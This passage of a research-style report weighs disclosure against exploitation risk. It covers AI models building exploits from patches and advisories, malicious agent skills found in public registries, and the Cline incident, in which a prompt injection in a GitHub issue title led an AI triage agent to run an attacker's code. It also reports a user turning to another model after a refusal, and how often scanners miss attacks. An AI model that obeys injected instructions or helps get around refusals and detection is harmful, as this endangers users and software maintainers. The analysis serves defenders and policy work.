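| --- | --- | --- |
| Mosk | 221 in products of Glasswing firms | Median of 0 days |
| Mandiant | 138 disclosed in 2023 | Average of 5 days |
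| Mosk | 1,265 in products of firms outside his three main groups | Median of 17 days |
| VulnCheck | Those in its count for the first half of 2026 | Median of 80 days |
| Mosk | 63 in products of Chinese firms | Median of 175 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 2,389 with evidence only after disclosure | Median of 298 days |

The median for Glasswing firms is zero because attackers were already exploiting 57% of the flaws in these firms' products when the vendor published them. For Chinese firms, the figure was 25%. Mosk thinks much of the difference comes from how soon attacks are detected. Many of the exploited flaws in Chinese firms' products are in routers and cameras, where observers tend to notice attacks later. The fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days could likewise mean that attackers are acting sooner, that observers are noticing attacks sooner, or both.

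A researcher deciding when to publish needs to know how soon the first attack will follow if nobody is using the flaw yet. Flaws that were already under attack lower the average time from disclosure to first attack, and catalogs that are slow to record attacks raise it. The safest course is to plan for the fast cases, because a short delay in releasing the details does little harm if attackers turn out to be slow.

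### Applying the figures to agent plugins

None of these researchers could assign flaws to different kinds of disclosure at random, so the comparison of full and limited disclosure could be wrong in either direction. People who find flaws choose how to publish them, and their reasons can also affect the number of attacks. Someone who finds a flaw may publish everything at once because attackers are already using it, which makes full disclosure look more dangerous than it is. Someone else may withhold the details of a flaw that would be especially easy to exploit, which makes full disclosure look safer than it is.

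The studies also provide little evidence on how the level of detail in a disclosure affects attacks. Arora and colleagues counted a flaw as published whether it appeared in a CERT/CC advisory or a post on a public mailing list, and some of those posts included working exploit code. Mosk recorded whether exploit code existed but did not estimate how much it raised a flaw's chance of being attacked. That effect would be hard to estimate reliably by comparing flaws with and without public code, since researchers may prefer to write demonstrations for the flaws that attackers also find interesting.

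The results apply best to fixable bugs in the coding agents themselves, such as Plugin4Shell, and less well to malicious plugins. Mitra and Ransbotham attribute the early end of attacks to defenses that make them ineffective. But when a registry removes a malicious plugin, a copycat can upload another under a new name, so the attacks may have no comparable end. Limited capacity may also restrain copycats less, because writing a malicious skill is usually much easier than exploiting a flaw in an operating system. For both reasons, publishing a complete malicious plugin could lead to more copying than these figures imply.

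## Experiments on how much detail an attacker needs

In an experiment, researchers can control what the attacker reads, which they can't do with statistics on past attacks. The attacker in recent experiments is usually an AI model, so researchers can easily repeat an attack with more or less information and count the successes.

### With and without the advisory

The best-known comparison, now mostly of historical interest, is *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 attacked test copies of software with 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when it could read the short public description of each flaw, and one (7%) when it could not. Nine other models exploited none even with the descriptions.

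These figures count a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. Single attempts with the description worked 40% of the time. Memory probably doesn't explain the successes, since the agent also exploited 9 of the 11 flaws that were newer than its training data. But the agent could use the description to search the web, so some of the 80-point difference may come from exploit code that other people had already published.

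If the difference comes from the descriptions, most of the uplift came from the advisory, the second of the five levels of detail. A proof of concept could have helped the agent exploit at most two more flaws, though it might have made individual attempts more reliable. The descriptions helped the agent exploit flaws as well as find them. Without descriptions, it identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of the five.

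Fang and colleagues described their agent's design and published its results, but they left out the prompt, which they offered to provide on request.

### What a patch gives away

Someone who withholds the details of a fixable bug usually can't withhold the patch. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much AI models could do with patches. An N-day is a flaw that the vendor has disclosed and fixed but some users have not yet patched.

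The first test used 18 security fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The models had the changed source code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix, but not the advisory, the finder's demonstration or internet access. The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft keeps that source code secret, so the models worked from the compiled programs, a partial reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short advisories.

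Each model had three tries at each flaw, with Anthropic's safeguards switched off. The model first had to crash the unpatched program, which showed that it had found the bug and could trigger it. Then it had to build a full exploit that ran the attacker's code or took control of the machine.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox flaws crashed (of 18) | 11 | 14 |
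| Full Firefox exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws crashed (of 21) | 15 | 18 |
| Full Windows exploits | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*, the eight Windows exploits took less than 18 hours and cost about $2,000 each. Patches reach users much more slowly. Half of the Firefox fixes were in Mozilla's public source code for at least 19 days before they were released, and Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to reach 90% of a company's computers.

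Xiao and colleagues did not test how much a published proof of concept would have helped, but their timings allow a rough estimate. Mythos Preview produced 13 of its 14 Firefox crashes within 40 minutes, so a published crash for any of those flaws would have saved an attacker with the same model well under an hour. A complete exploit would have saved more. For 10 of the Firefox flaws and 13 of the Windows flaws, the model failed to build one in three tries.

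The tests also left out much of a real attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own, not the whole browser, and attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic's staff built the test setup, so the experiment does not fully support the claim that an attacker needs "no specialized expertise". But models are improving quickly, and Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, crashed only 2 of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview was available only to selected organizations, but The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* notes that Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5, a version with stronger safety restrictions.

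Packages from npm are more like agent plugins than browsers or operating systems are, and writing exploits for them is much cheaper. In *Pocevolve*, Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) gave models the patches for 190 flaws in JavaScript packages and the packages' code, but no vulnerability reports. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, wrote a working proof of concept for 19.5% of the flaws. Qwen3.7-Plus, a recent model, succeeded on 77.9% with the same plain prompting and 85.3% when software revised the prompt after each failure. The average cost was at most 25 cents per flaw. Some of the flaws are years old, and the newer model may have seen published exploits for them in training, so its success rate on new flaws could be lower.

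The same paper found that developers committed the fix before public disclosure for 97% of 26,803 flaws with a patch on GitHub, by a median of 18 days. Withholding the description during that time keeps it from users as well, while an attacker who watches the project can already study the fix.

The wording around a patch still makes a difference. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced just over half of 100 Linux kernel flaws from their patches. Removing some of the agents' tools had little effect on their success, but the commit message, the developer's note explaining the change, was critical. A maintainer can therefore make an attacker's work harder by writing a note that reveals little, but this also hides the urgency from users who read it. The agents in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) did poorly on 80 web flaws when information was incomplete. The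 gap between GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.7-Plus suggests that missing information is less of an obstacle for newer models.

### When a rumor is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported in August 2026 that his agents could find an exploit before a public patch existed, "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). According to Willison (2026), in *28th August 2026*, Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

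This is an anecdote about one expert who knew the software well and knew that the bug was real. An attacker following up rumors would waste time on false ones. Nobody has published a count of how often the method fails. Madhavapeddy added that a website began receiving suspicious requests about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion. Attackers may have been monitoring public code automatically, but the timing could also be a coincidence, since scanners probe public websites all the time.

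A second anecdote comes from October 2026, when somebody posted a video of an attack on PHP, the language behind much of the web. The video showed a working proof of concept but only a few details. The poster then deleted it, but copies spread, and according to an account on Willison's site, the video sped up other people's proofs of concept. Those people also had other information, so it is hard to judge how much the video contributed.

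If hints like these are often enough for an attacker, a bare announcement is riskier than its place at the bottom of the scale suggests, which also matters for the debate over embargoes. Vague hints probably help most when the attacker can inspect the code and test guesses easily, as with open-source packages. They are less useful against a private service that locks out anyone who makes too many strange requests.

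### Published code that does not work

*Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether published proofs of concept are ready to use. The study sampled 150 flaws that each had at least one published proof of concept. Participants with more than three years of security experience tried to reproduce each flaw using only the published reports, and succeeded with 42 (28%).

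Many reports left out the affected version, the setup or the steps needed to trigger the flaw. After repairs, the participants could reproduce 118 of the 150. They fixed 27 cases by combining several reports on the same flaw, and the other 49 by using a chatbot to fill in missing details, diagnose errors or rewrite the code. The examples in the paper used a version of ChatGPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models.

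Participants reproduced flaws more often with runnable code than with instructions for carrying out the attack by hand. They directly reproduced 34 of the 83 flaws with code and 8 of the 67 without it. The paper gives the success rate with code as 51%, but 34 of 83 is 41%. After repairs, the totals rose to 79 and 39. The two groups contained different kinds of flaws, so the code may not explain the whole difference.

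The 28% figure probably overstates what a beginner could do, because these participants knew the field. But it also understates the danger, because most of the flaws that nobody could reproduce were ones where participants couldn't set up the vulnerable software, often because the old version was no longer available. An attacker whose target already runs that version would need to install it only to practice.

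### What withholding code still achieves

These experiments weaken the case for withholding a proof of concept after a patch is public. If a capable attacker can rebuild it in an hour, withholding it delays the attacker by only that long, while users may need a week or more to install the fix.

But many attackers don't have a strong model, the patience to supervise it or a suitable test setup. Some use models that refuse such requests, and don't know how to get around the refusal. Working code removes these obstacles. So there are still attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who can use a method but couldn't have discovered it. AI takes some people out of this group, because they can now work from a patch alone, and adds others who previously couldn't have used published code.

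The second group makes the effect of AI harder to predict. Participants in Dang and colleagues' study used a chatbot to repair broken code, and an unskilled attacker can do the same. A flawed proof of concept that a beginner could not have fixed in 2020 may now be a useful starting point. AI can therefore make it less useful to withhold code from experts, while also increasing how much beginners gain when code is released.

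A sensible compromise is to release the advisory with the patch and withhold the exploit code until most users have updated. The delay won't stop the best-equipped attackers, but it keeps an easy tool from the others while the most users are exposed. It is less useful if somebody else has already published working code. Researchers also can't infer from laboratory success how many people will attack. In Mosk's field data, the number of exploited flaws stayed flat while public exploit code increased.

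### Proofs of concept as material for detection

Holding code back also has a downside for defenders. Organizations that can't patch immediately often rely on detection rules, which search a server's logs for signs of a particular attack. Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026) studied 45 flaws with public exploit code, most of them in web software, in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*. The three large rule collections they checked had rules for only 37 of the flaws. For 33 of those 37, the exploit code was public before the first rule, by a median of 22 days.

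So for about three weeks, attackers typically had ready-made code that none of these collections had a rule to detect. But publishing exploit code can also help defenders, because the code contains most of what a rule writer needs, such as the address an attack contacts and the data it sends. The rules that Shoaib and colleagues built used 136 such values, and only 5 of them appeared in the official public descriptions of the flaws. For 38 of 43 flaws, the description contained none.

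Their program, Encore, reads a proof of concept without running it, works out what traces the attack would leave on the victim's server, and writes the rules, usually in about a second. Its rules detected attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws, even though those attacks used code written by different people from those who wrote the proofs of concept. Rules written by analysts at Splunk, a security company, detected attacks on 32. Rules that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote from the same proofs of concept detected attacks on 32 and 31.

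Many of Encore's detections are only leads for an analyst to check. For 12 flaws, its rules matched the exploit itself and raised no false alarms on 27,081 harmless requests. Its rules for the other flaws detected only that someone had contacted the vulnerable part of the program, which ordinary users may also do, and they produced 9,113 leads on the same harmless requests.

If defenders used such a tool on the day a proof of concept came out, the 22-day gap could mostly disappear. That would help organizations with log monitoring and staff to respond, but would do little for an individual developer, who probably has neither.

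A finder could instead give the code privately to companies that write detection rules and let them publish the rules. The most precise rules would still reveal fragments of the attack, but defenders would not have to handle untrusted code. Shoaib and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2.5% of more than 20,000 GitHub repositories offering proofs of concept were probably malicious themselves.

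Defenders can also use AI to rebuild a proof of concept from a patch, and Tran and colleagues designed their system for this purpose. A large company could do this routinely, but the maintainer of a small project may lack the time, so withholding the proof of concept can leave small defenders worse off than large ones.

### Malware that needs no exploit

In nearly all of these experiments, the hard part was turning knowledge of a flaw into a working attack. Plugin malware often doesn't require that step. The malicious calculator skill that Liu and colleagues described did not have to break into anything, because the user had installed it. Someone planning a similar attack would not need to study a patch or turn a crash into an exploit.

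The closest experiment concerns malware reports. The security company Trend Micro had published an analysis of the tools used by Earth Alux, an espionage group. Trend Micro's *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime* describes a 2025 experiment in which its researchers gave that analysis to Claude Opus 4 and tried to recreate similar tools. CIONET's *Do security blogs enable vibe coded cybercrime* describes the result as fragments of code that resembled the original. The fear, according to heise online's *Vibe malware*, is that criminals will no longer need to know how to program. ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* reports that Trend Micro responded by urging caution about how much detail companies publish.

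Attackers do read such reports. Trend Micro points to leaked chats in which members of the Conti ransomware gang discussed security companies' posts. But the fragments the model wrote are not a working espionage kit, and their resemblance to the original doesn't show how much the report helped. To measure that, researchers would have to compare them with what the same model writes from only a one-sentence request. The difference could be small for simple malware, since a good coding model doesn't need a report to write a script that copies files to a server.

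The harder parts of attacking with a malicious plugin are getting it past a registry's checks and persuading developers to install it. A report that explains how one attacker did both could help a copycat more than the plugin's code would. None of these experiments tested that kind of information, which researchers can usually leave out of an advisory.

The detection results also apply only partly to malicious skills. Exploits for the same flaw usually have to reach the same vulnerable part of the program, whoever writes them, so a detection rule has something fixed to look for. Shoaib and colleagues tried 64 alternative proofs of concept, and the rules built from 59 of them caught the attack. A malicious skill has no such fixed point, because a copycat can reword all the instructions and send the stolen data to a new address. A published sample is therefore better for catching exact copies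 than imitations.

The experiments apply most directly to bugs in the agents themselves, such as Plugin4Shell. When a vendor releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions, as they would with Firefox. A design weakness has no patch to compare, so if the vendor's documentation doesn't make the danger obvious, the researcher's article may be an attacker's best clue. In that case, withholding the technique could delay attackers longer than it would for a patched bug.

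## What malicious plugins in public registries look like

If attackers were adopting the techniques that researchers publish, those techniques should become more common in the malware found in public registries. Several groups have examined tens of thousands of skills, which allows a rough check. Most of the malicious skills they found rely on old and simple methods, and very few use the attacks on AI agents that researchers have described.

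### From 98,380 skills to 157

The study of 98,380 skills first appeared in February 2026, and its current version is *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In January 2026, the researchers crawled skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community sites that list skills stored in public GitHub repositories. They then narrowed the collection in three steps:

1. Software searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, and a language model read the written instructions for signs of manipulation. This left 4,287 candidates.
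2. The researchers ran each candidate several times on an isolated system stocked with fake passwords, with a limit of 60 seconds. 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undisclosed website.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the rest were honest tools that need sensitive access, such as password managers and programs for security testing.

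About three-quarters of the 157 malicious skills ran commands or downloaded code from elsewhere, and about two-thirds collected passwords or access keys. Sixteen mainly tried to override the agent's other instructions. One email skill, for example, included an instruction to copy every message to the attacker without telling the user. Six skills attacked the agent software itself, and one of these sent everything the user typed through the attacker's server.

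A single actor produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%) by filling in one template with different brand names. These aren't copycat attacks, since the same actor made all of them, but they mean that percentages calculated across the malicious skills partly reflect that actor's methods.

### Why 36.8% of skills with "flaws" is not a malware rate

The security company Snyk audited 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub, the registry for a popular open-source agent called OpenClaw. According to their technical report, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who did the audit, found a security issue of some kind in 1,467 skills, or 36.8%. They confirmed 76 as malicious, and their prompt injection detector flagged 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. In the headline of its post about the audit, Snyk (2026) wrongly claimed "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills.

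Many of the issues are risks that come with a useful feature. A skill that reads web pages has an issue because someone could plant a prompt injection on a page. A skill that can make payments also has one, even though the user may want that feature. Among the 100 most popular skills on another registry, skills.sh, none triggered a critical-level detector, but 9% triggered the detector for reading outside content.

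The count of 76 malicious skills out of 3,984, or 1.9%, is rough. Snyk's staff didn't have time to review everything their scanners flagged, so the true number was probably higher, but they also counted a skill again each time somebody republished it under a new name.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in ClawHub's own scans of the skills public on 31 May 2026. ClawHub's automated review labelled 37.8% of them suspicious and 0.3% malicious. "Suspicious" here means a user should look more closely before trusting the skill. One skill labelled suspicious was a genuine remote control for a TV device, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer who hadn't properly explained all the ways it could receive commands.

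| Source | Skills examined | Flagged on a broad definition | Judged malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 1,467 (36.8%) | 76 (1.9%), confirmed by hand |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 25,504 (37.8%) | 206 (0.3%), by automated verdict |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 (0.16%), confirmed by running and reviewing them |

Only the last column is relevant to copycat attacks, and its numbers are so small that one busy attacker can change them a lot.

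### A narrow range of attacks

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) has the largest collection of malicious skills found in the wild. The collection contains 703 skills from ClawHub, all of which two researchers checked by hand. Of these, 609 (86.6%) delivered ordinary malware. Typically, the skill listed another program as a requirement, and an agent or user who installed that program installed the malware. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills (81%), and 247 targeted cryptocurrency.

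Guo and colleagues drew up a grid of attacks from earlier work on malicious software packages and prompt injection, to see how much of the possible range the skills found in the wild covered. The grid combines 15 kinds of harm with different ways of delivering and hiding them, making 108 combinations, and they built samples for all of them. In the wild, however, only 12 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent itself, for example by changing its goals, its identity or the order in which it obeys instructions.

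More inventive skills also appeared early. On 5 February 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described five skills on ClawHub that each used a different technique. One gave an attacker remote control, one left a way back into the machine, and one stole access keys. The other two were more specific to AI agents. One told the agent to recruit other agents, but it looked like an art project or social experiment. The other wrote itself into the files an agent reads at the start of every session, but it described itself as a benign demonstration. New techniques can therefore reach a public registry quickly without criminals having put them there.

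The 86.6% figure overstates how dominant large campaigns are, because Guo and colleagues started with skills that had already been reported and then added others by the same accounts. This sampling method can't fully explain the dominance, though. Liu and colleagues crawled their registries without starting from a list of known malware, and they also found one actor behind more than half of the cases.

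Second, how varied the attacks look depends on how researchers label them. Guo and colleagues report that prompt injection is nearly absent from their sample from the wild, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found it in 91% of their confirmed malicious skills. Much of this disagreement is probably about terminology. A skill that tells an agent to install a fake requirement uses deceptive instructions to deliver ordinary malware, so it could be labeled as either prompt injection or ordinary malware. Guo and colleagues even use a skill of this type as their introductory example of prompt injection. Both groups found that the final harm is usually familiar.

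### Are the subtle attacks rare, or just hard to detect?

The range may be narrow because attackers don't need the newer methods. In early February 2026, publishing on ClawHub required a file of instructions and a GitHub account at least a week old, and there was no security review. An attacker who can get a password stealer onto people's machines that way has little reason to study research on manipulating an agent's memory.

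Subtle attacks also seem harder to get right. When Guo and colleagues had an AI system write malicious skills, 94.5% of the code-based ones worked, compared with 75.8% of those using prompt injection. The second figure overstates success because it includes cases in which the agent noticed the injection and refused to follow it.

Attackers do copy published material, but much of what they copy is older than coding agents. The malicious calculator skill contained code functionally identical to code in a malicious Python package, with only the attacker's address changed. By the usual standard of shared code, this is good evidence of copying. But the code is a standard way to take remote control of a computer, so the skill's author could have found it in many places without reading anything about skills.

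The other explanation is that subtle attacks are common and detectors miss them. Detectors do perform worse on these attacks. In the wild sample, VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials in other ways. AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner that uses a language model, caught about 99% of code-based attacks in the full benchmark and 75% of prompt injections. The best scanner caught nearly 98% of prompt injections, but it also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless skills. At that rate, it would raise nearly 16,000 false alarms on a registry the size of ClawHub.

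The study by Liu and colleagues has a similar limitation. They kept a search pattern if it appeared in documented incidents or matched a standard list of risks for AI agents, so a new kind of attack might not have matched any of the 14 patterns. They did not report checking a sample of the 94,093 skills that matched none. They reviewed 413 of the candidates that their tests had failed to confirm, and 1.9% were missed attacks, which would mean about 80 missed attacks among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93% contained code that runs only under some condition the 60-second tests hadn't met. Such code isn't necessarily malicious, but the study doesn't establish how much of it is.

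Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, come closest to measuring what scanners miss. Two reviewers with security experience judged 180 skills from ClawHub without seeing the verdicts of its three scanners. Individually, the scanners had caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a flag. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. However, they flagged anything that deserved a human look, including careless handling of private data, so these skills aren't necessarily malware. The estimates apply only to a pool of 276 skills that hadn't changed since March.

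A rough calculation suggests that poor detection alone would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. Suppose detectors catch 90% of conventional malicious skills but only 20% of those that attack the agent itself. Correcting the MalSkillBench counts for this would raise the share of attacks on the agent from 1.7% to about 7%. For the two kinds to be equally common, detectors that catch 90% of conventional malicious skills would have to catch only about one in 64 of the attacks on agents. These figures are only a guide, because the calculation treats the 703 skills as the result of an even search, which they weren't.

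Better data could separate the two explanations:

- **A random sample of skills that no scanner flagged.** Reviewers would need to run them for longer than a minute and record malice separately from carelessness. If subtle attacks are rare there too, attackers aren't using them much. Koc and colleagues suggest a human-checked set for ClawHub, but one weighted toward doubtful cases such as those where scanners disagree. It could say little about the 47% of skills on which every scanner was silent.
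- **Catch rates for each kind of attack.** Researchers could run harmless test skills through a registry's actual scanners, with the registry's consent, and use the results to correct the counts.
- **Investigations that start from victims.** If someone's access keys are stolen, an investigator can work back to the skill responsible, whether or not a scanner ever flagged it.

None of this would show that attackers had learned a technique from a publication. To show that, researchers would also need to know when each technique first appeared in a registry, including in skills that have since disappeared. Those dates are getting harder to reconstruct. Xiong and Zhang report that the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible between March and June 2026.

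### What registries did after the reports

Liu and colleagues reported all 157 malicious skills privately before they published. According to the paper's abstract, 93.6% of the skills (147) were removed within 30 days. The paper gives a rate of 100% elsewhere because the registries later dealt with the remaining ten. The 30-day figure better measures how quickly reporting protects people. Some removals may be incomplete, since the two sites can drop a listing without deleting the files from GitHub.

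These removals are a benefit of private reports to the registries, not of publishing details. Liu and colleagues argue that their paper gives attackers no new abilities because attackers were already using the techniques. That is reasonable for the techniques but less so for complete samples, because once a registry removes a skill, a published copy may be the easiest one to find. The researchers seem to have recognized this, since they give full samples only to people who apply, state their institution and purpose, and agree not to share the samples.

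The changes at ClawHub are better evidence for public disclosure. In February 2026, after reports on the ClawHavoc campaign and other malicious skills, ClawHub began scanning every new skill with VirusTotal (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenClaw said ClawHub would block skills judged malicious, put a warning on suspicious ones and rescan every skill daily. It acknowledged that a carefully written prompt injection could still get through. In June, ClawHub added a third scanner, began running its checks before skills were published and gave each skill a card describing what it does and where it came from.

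Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, says the February findings prompted the scanning. Those findings included public counts of malicious skills and descriptions of how they worked. Publishing complete malware would probably have added little, because ClawHub can send the files to VirusTotal itself.

The scanning's effect on the amount of malware is harder to measure. The malicious share of skills was 1.9% in Snyk's February audit and 0.3% in ClawHub's own data at the end of May. But Snyk included skills that ClawHub had already taken down, and the two groups defined and confirmed malice differently. The registry had also become much larger, so a smaller share could still mean more malicious skills.

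Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub was still failing to block between February and May 2026. Two installed password stealers on Macs, and a third delivered malware from the same server as the early campaigns. The other two made money in ways that Unit 42 considered new. One posed as a financial adviser and steered users to links that earned its author a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency to push up the price of a token that the skill's operator had bought cheaply. The attackers seem to have invented these two methods themselves when they saw a way to profit.

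The two Mac password stealers are the closest thing in the registry data to a copycat attack. Somebody published them on 17 May, using the same kind of fake requirement as ClawHavoc but a new server and different malware. That could have been a copycat or the original group. Even if it was a copycat, the published reports may have helped only a little, because more than 300 skills on ClawHub had already used the same pattern. The case does show that a well-publicized method could still get past the registry's checks three months later.

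Publicity also didn't guarantee removal. The security company JFrog publicly described the third skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them directly. In February, 8 of Snyk's 76 confirmed malicious skills were still available on the day it published, and some of them followed patterns that others had already reported.

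Scanners were still missing ordinary malware in November. ThreatRoundup reported that one of the TrojanPony skills, which install a conventional password stealer, remained on skills.sh with passing marks from three security audits. As long as scanners miss malware like this, attackers have little need for anything more sophisticated.

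## Cases in which attacks followed researchers' work on AI tools

In a few cases, there are dated records of both a researcher's work and an attack that came soon after. These can be checked for signs of copying, such as shared code or wording, whereas counts of malicious skills can't show what any one attacker had read.

### Cline: an attack during the embargo

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. Developers can use it as an extension for their code editor or as a command-line program from npm. In December 2025, its maintainers set up an AI agent, Claude, to answer new GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests that people post on a project's page.

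Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains how this exposed Cline's releases to attack. Claude read the title of every new issue and could run commands, so anyone with a GitHub account could put a prompt injection in a title and get Claude to run their code. That code couldn't reach the tokens Cline used to publish new versions, but it could tamper with stored files that a nightly publishing job would load later, and that job had the tokens. The tokens also worked for ordinary releases, so an attacker could have sent malware to every Cline user with automatic updates.

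Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw in late December. Most dates in this table come from his own account. The dates of his tests and the January attack come from Michael Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), which reconstructs the attack from public records.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw to Cline through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. |
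| 2 January | He tries out the attack on a copy of Cline's code in a public repository of his own. |
| 8 and 18 January | He emails a Cline developer and messages the chief executive. Neither replies. |
| 28 January | A stranger opens an issue on Cline's real page with a prompt injection in the title, and closes it about five minutes later. |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly publishing job fails several times in an unusual way. |
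| 7 February | Khan emails Cline again and gets only a ticket number. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his article. About 30 minutes later, Cline fixes the flaw by removing the AI agent. It also starts replacing its tokens. |
| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to have working Cline tokens. Khan forwards the claim to Cline. |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old tokens. |
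| 17 February | Somebody uses a token that still works to publish an unauthorized version of the command-line program. Cline replaces it about eight hours later. |

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February and left the exposed one active. The unauthorized version did little harm. It differed from the real one only by also installing OpenClaw, a legitimate agent.

By 17 February, the flaw Khan disclosed had been gone for eight days, and the attacker was using a token stolen earlier. The opening of Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives the impression that the attacker copied Khan's disclosure, because it describes the disclosure and then continues, "Eight days later, an unknown actor exploited the same flaw". Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, mentions the unrevoked token and the suspicious failures later in the article.

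The thief almost certainly took the token before Khan's article came out. Stealing it meant tampering with the stored files and then waiting for the publishing job, which ran at about 2 a.m. UTC. Cline removed the AI agent half an hour after the article appeared and stopped the publishing jobs from loading stored files the same day. Somebody who learned of the flaw from the article would have had very little time to tamper with the files, and the publishing job would probably have ignored them.

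There is good evidence that the attacker copied from Khan's test repository. The title of the issue on 28 January contained an instruction for Claude to install a package with the same invented name that Khan had used in his tests, and it pointed to the attacker's code in the same way. The example in Khan's later article used a different name. Khan also confirmed to Bargury that the repository had been public "until recently", so the attacker could have seen it.

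The attacker may also have used Cacheract, an open-source tool Khan had released earlier that automates the tampering with stored files. The failures in Cline's publishing job left a trace that is typical of Cacheract when it malfunctions, and Khan thinks somebody successfully tampered with the files, possibly with this tool. This evidence is weaker than the shared name, because the trace shows a kind of failure and not the tool's code. If the attacker did use Cacheract, publishing it helped them more than the article did, since the tool handled the most technical part of the attack.

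### How much depends on Bargury's reconstruction

The attack of 28 January is known only through Bargury's work. The issue is no longer on GitHub, but its text and time are well established because Bargury recovered them from GH Archive, an independent log of public activity on the site. It is also well established that the issue was not one of Khan's tests, because Khan told Bargury which of the accounts involved were his own.

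Other parts are Bargury's inferences. He thinks the attacker found the test repository by watching Khan's public activity on GitHub, which is plausible, but no record shows it. He also assumes that the same person opened the issue and published the unauthorized version. The person who opened the issue could instead have passed the token on, or somebody else could have stolen it separately. In either case, the copying on 28 January would still be well established, but it might have had nothing to do with the release on 17 February.

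The attacker's scripts would help settle this, but they are also gone from GitHub. Bargury writes that he couldn't recover them, but elsewhere he lists one as recovered. He did the investigation in about a day with an AI tool built on Claude Code, so some mistakes are unsurprising.

Bargury also concludes that the attacker was a bug hunter showing off a flaw, not a criminal. A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for people to attack. The harmless change to Cline fits this explanation. So does the anonymous email, if the same person sent it, since a thief would have little reason to warn anyone that the tokens still worked.

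### What Khan's tests and his article changed

The New Relic attack makes it harder to say how much Khan's tests helped the attacker. It used a different technique that didn't involve prompt injection, so the attacker could find and exploit weaknesses in automated GitHub jobs without Khan's help. Aikido Security had also publicly described the exact kind of mistake that Cline had made. But GitHub hosts many projects, and a public copy of Cline's code with attacks in it showed the attacker which project to try and how.

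The benefit of the article is clearer. Cline ignored Khan's private report for 39 days, then fixed the flaw within about half an hour of the article's publication. It later admitted its response time was "unacceptable". It also revoked the tokens for the two stores that distribute the editor extension. If Khan had stayed silent, the attacker might have kept access to those stores as well. The article may have influenced when the attacker used the npm token, for example by making them want to prove it still worked, but it didn't give them the token.

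Khan might have done better to publish sooner. The attack came on day 27 of the embargo, after Cline had failed to answer his report, an email and a direct message. A public warning on 20 January would probably have led to the same quick fix, a week before anybody attacked. Other attackers would have read the warning too, but they would have had only about half an hour to act. But Khan couldn't have known that Cline would react so fast, and with a slower vendor, publishing early could have given attackers enough time.

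Khan could also have kept his tests private without losing anything. Because they were public, anyone who looked at his GitHub accounts could see the attack while the embargo kept Cline's users from learning about the flaw.

A short notice telling Cline to switch off its AI agent might have been enough to get the fix. Cline already had the technical details from the private report, so Khan's more detailed article added only public attention. The notice would have been only slightly safer, though, because Cline's setup was public and a reader who knew about the agent could have worked out the rest.

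### O'Reilly's demonstration and ClawHavoc

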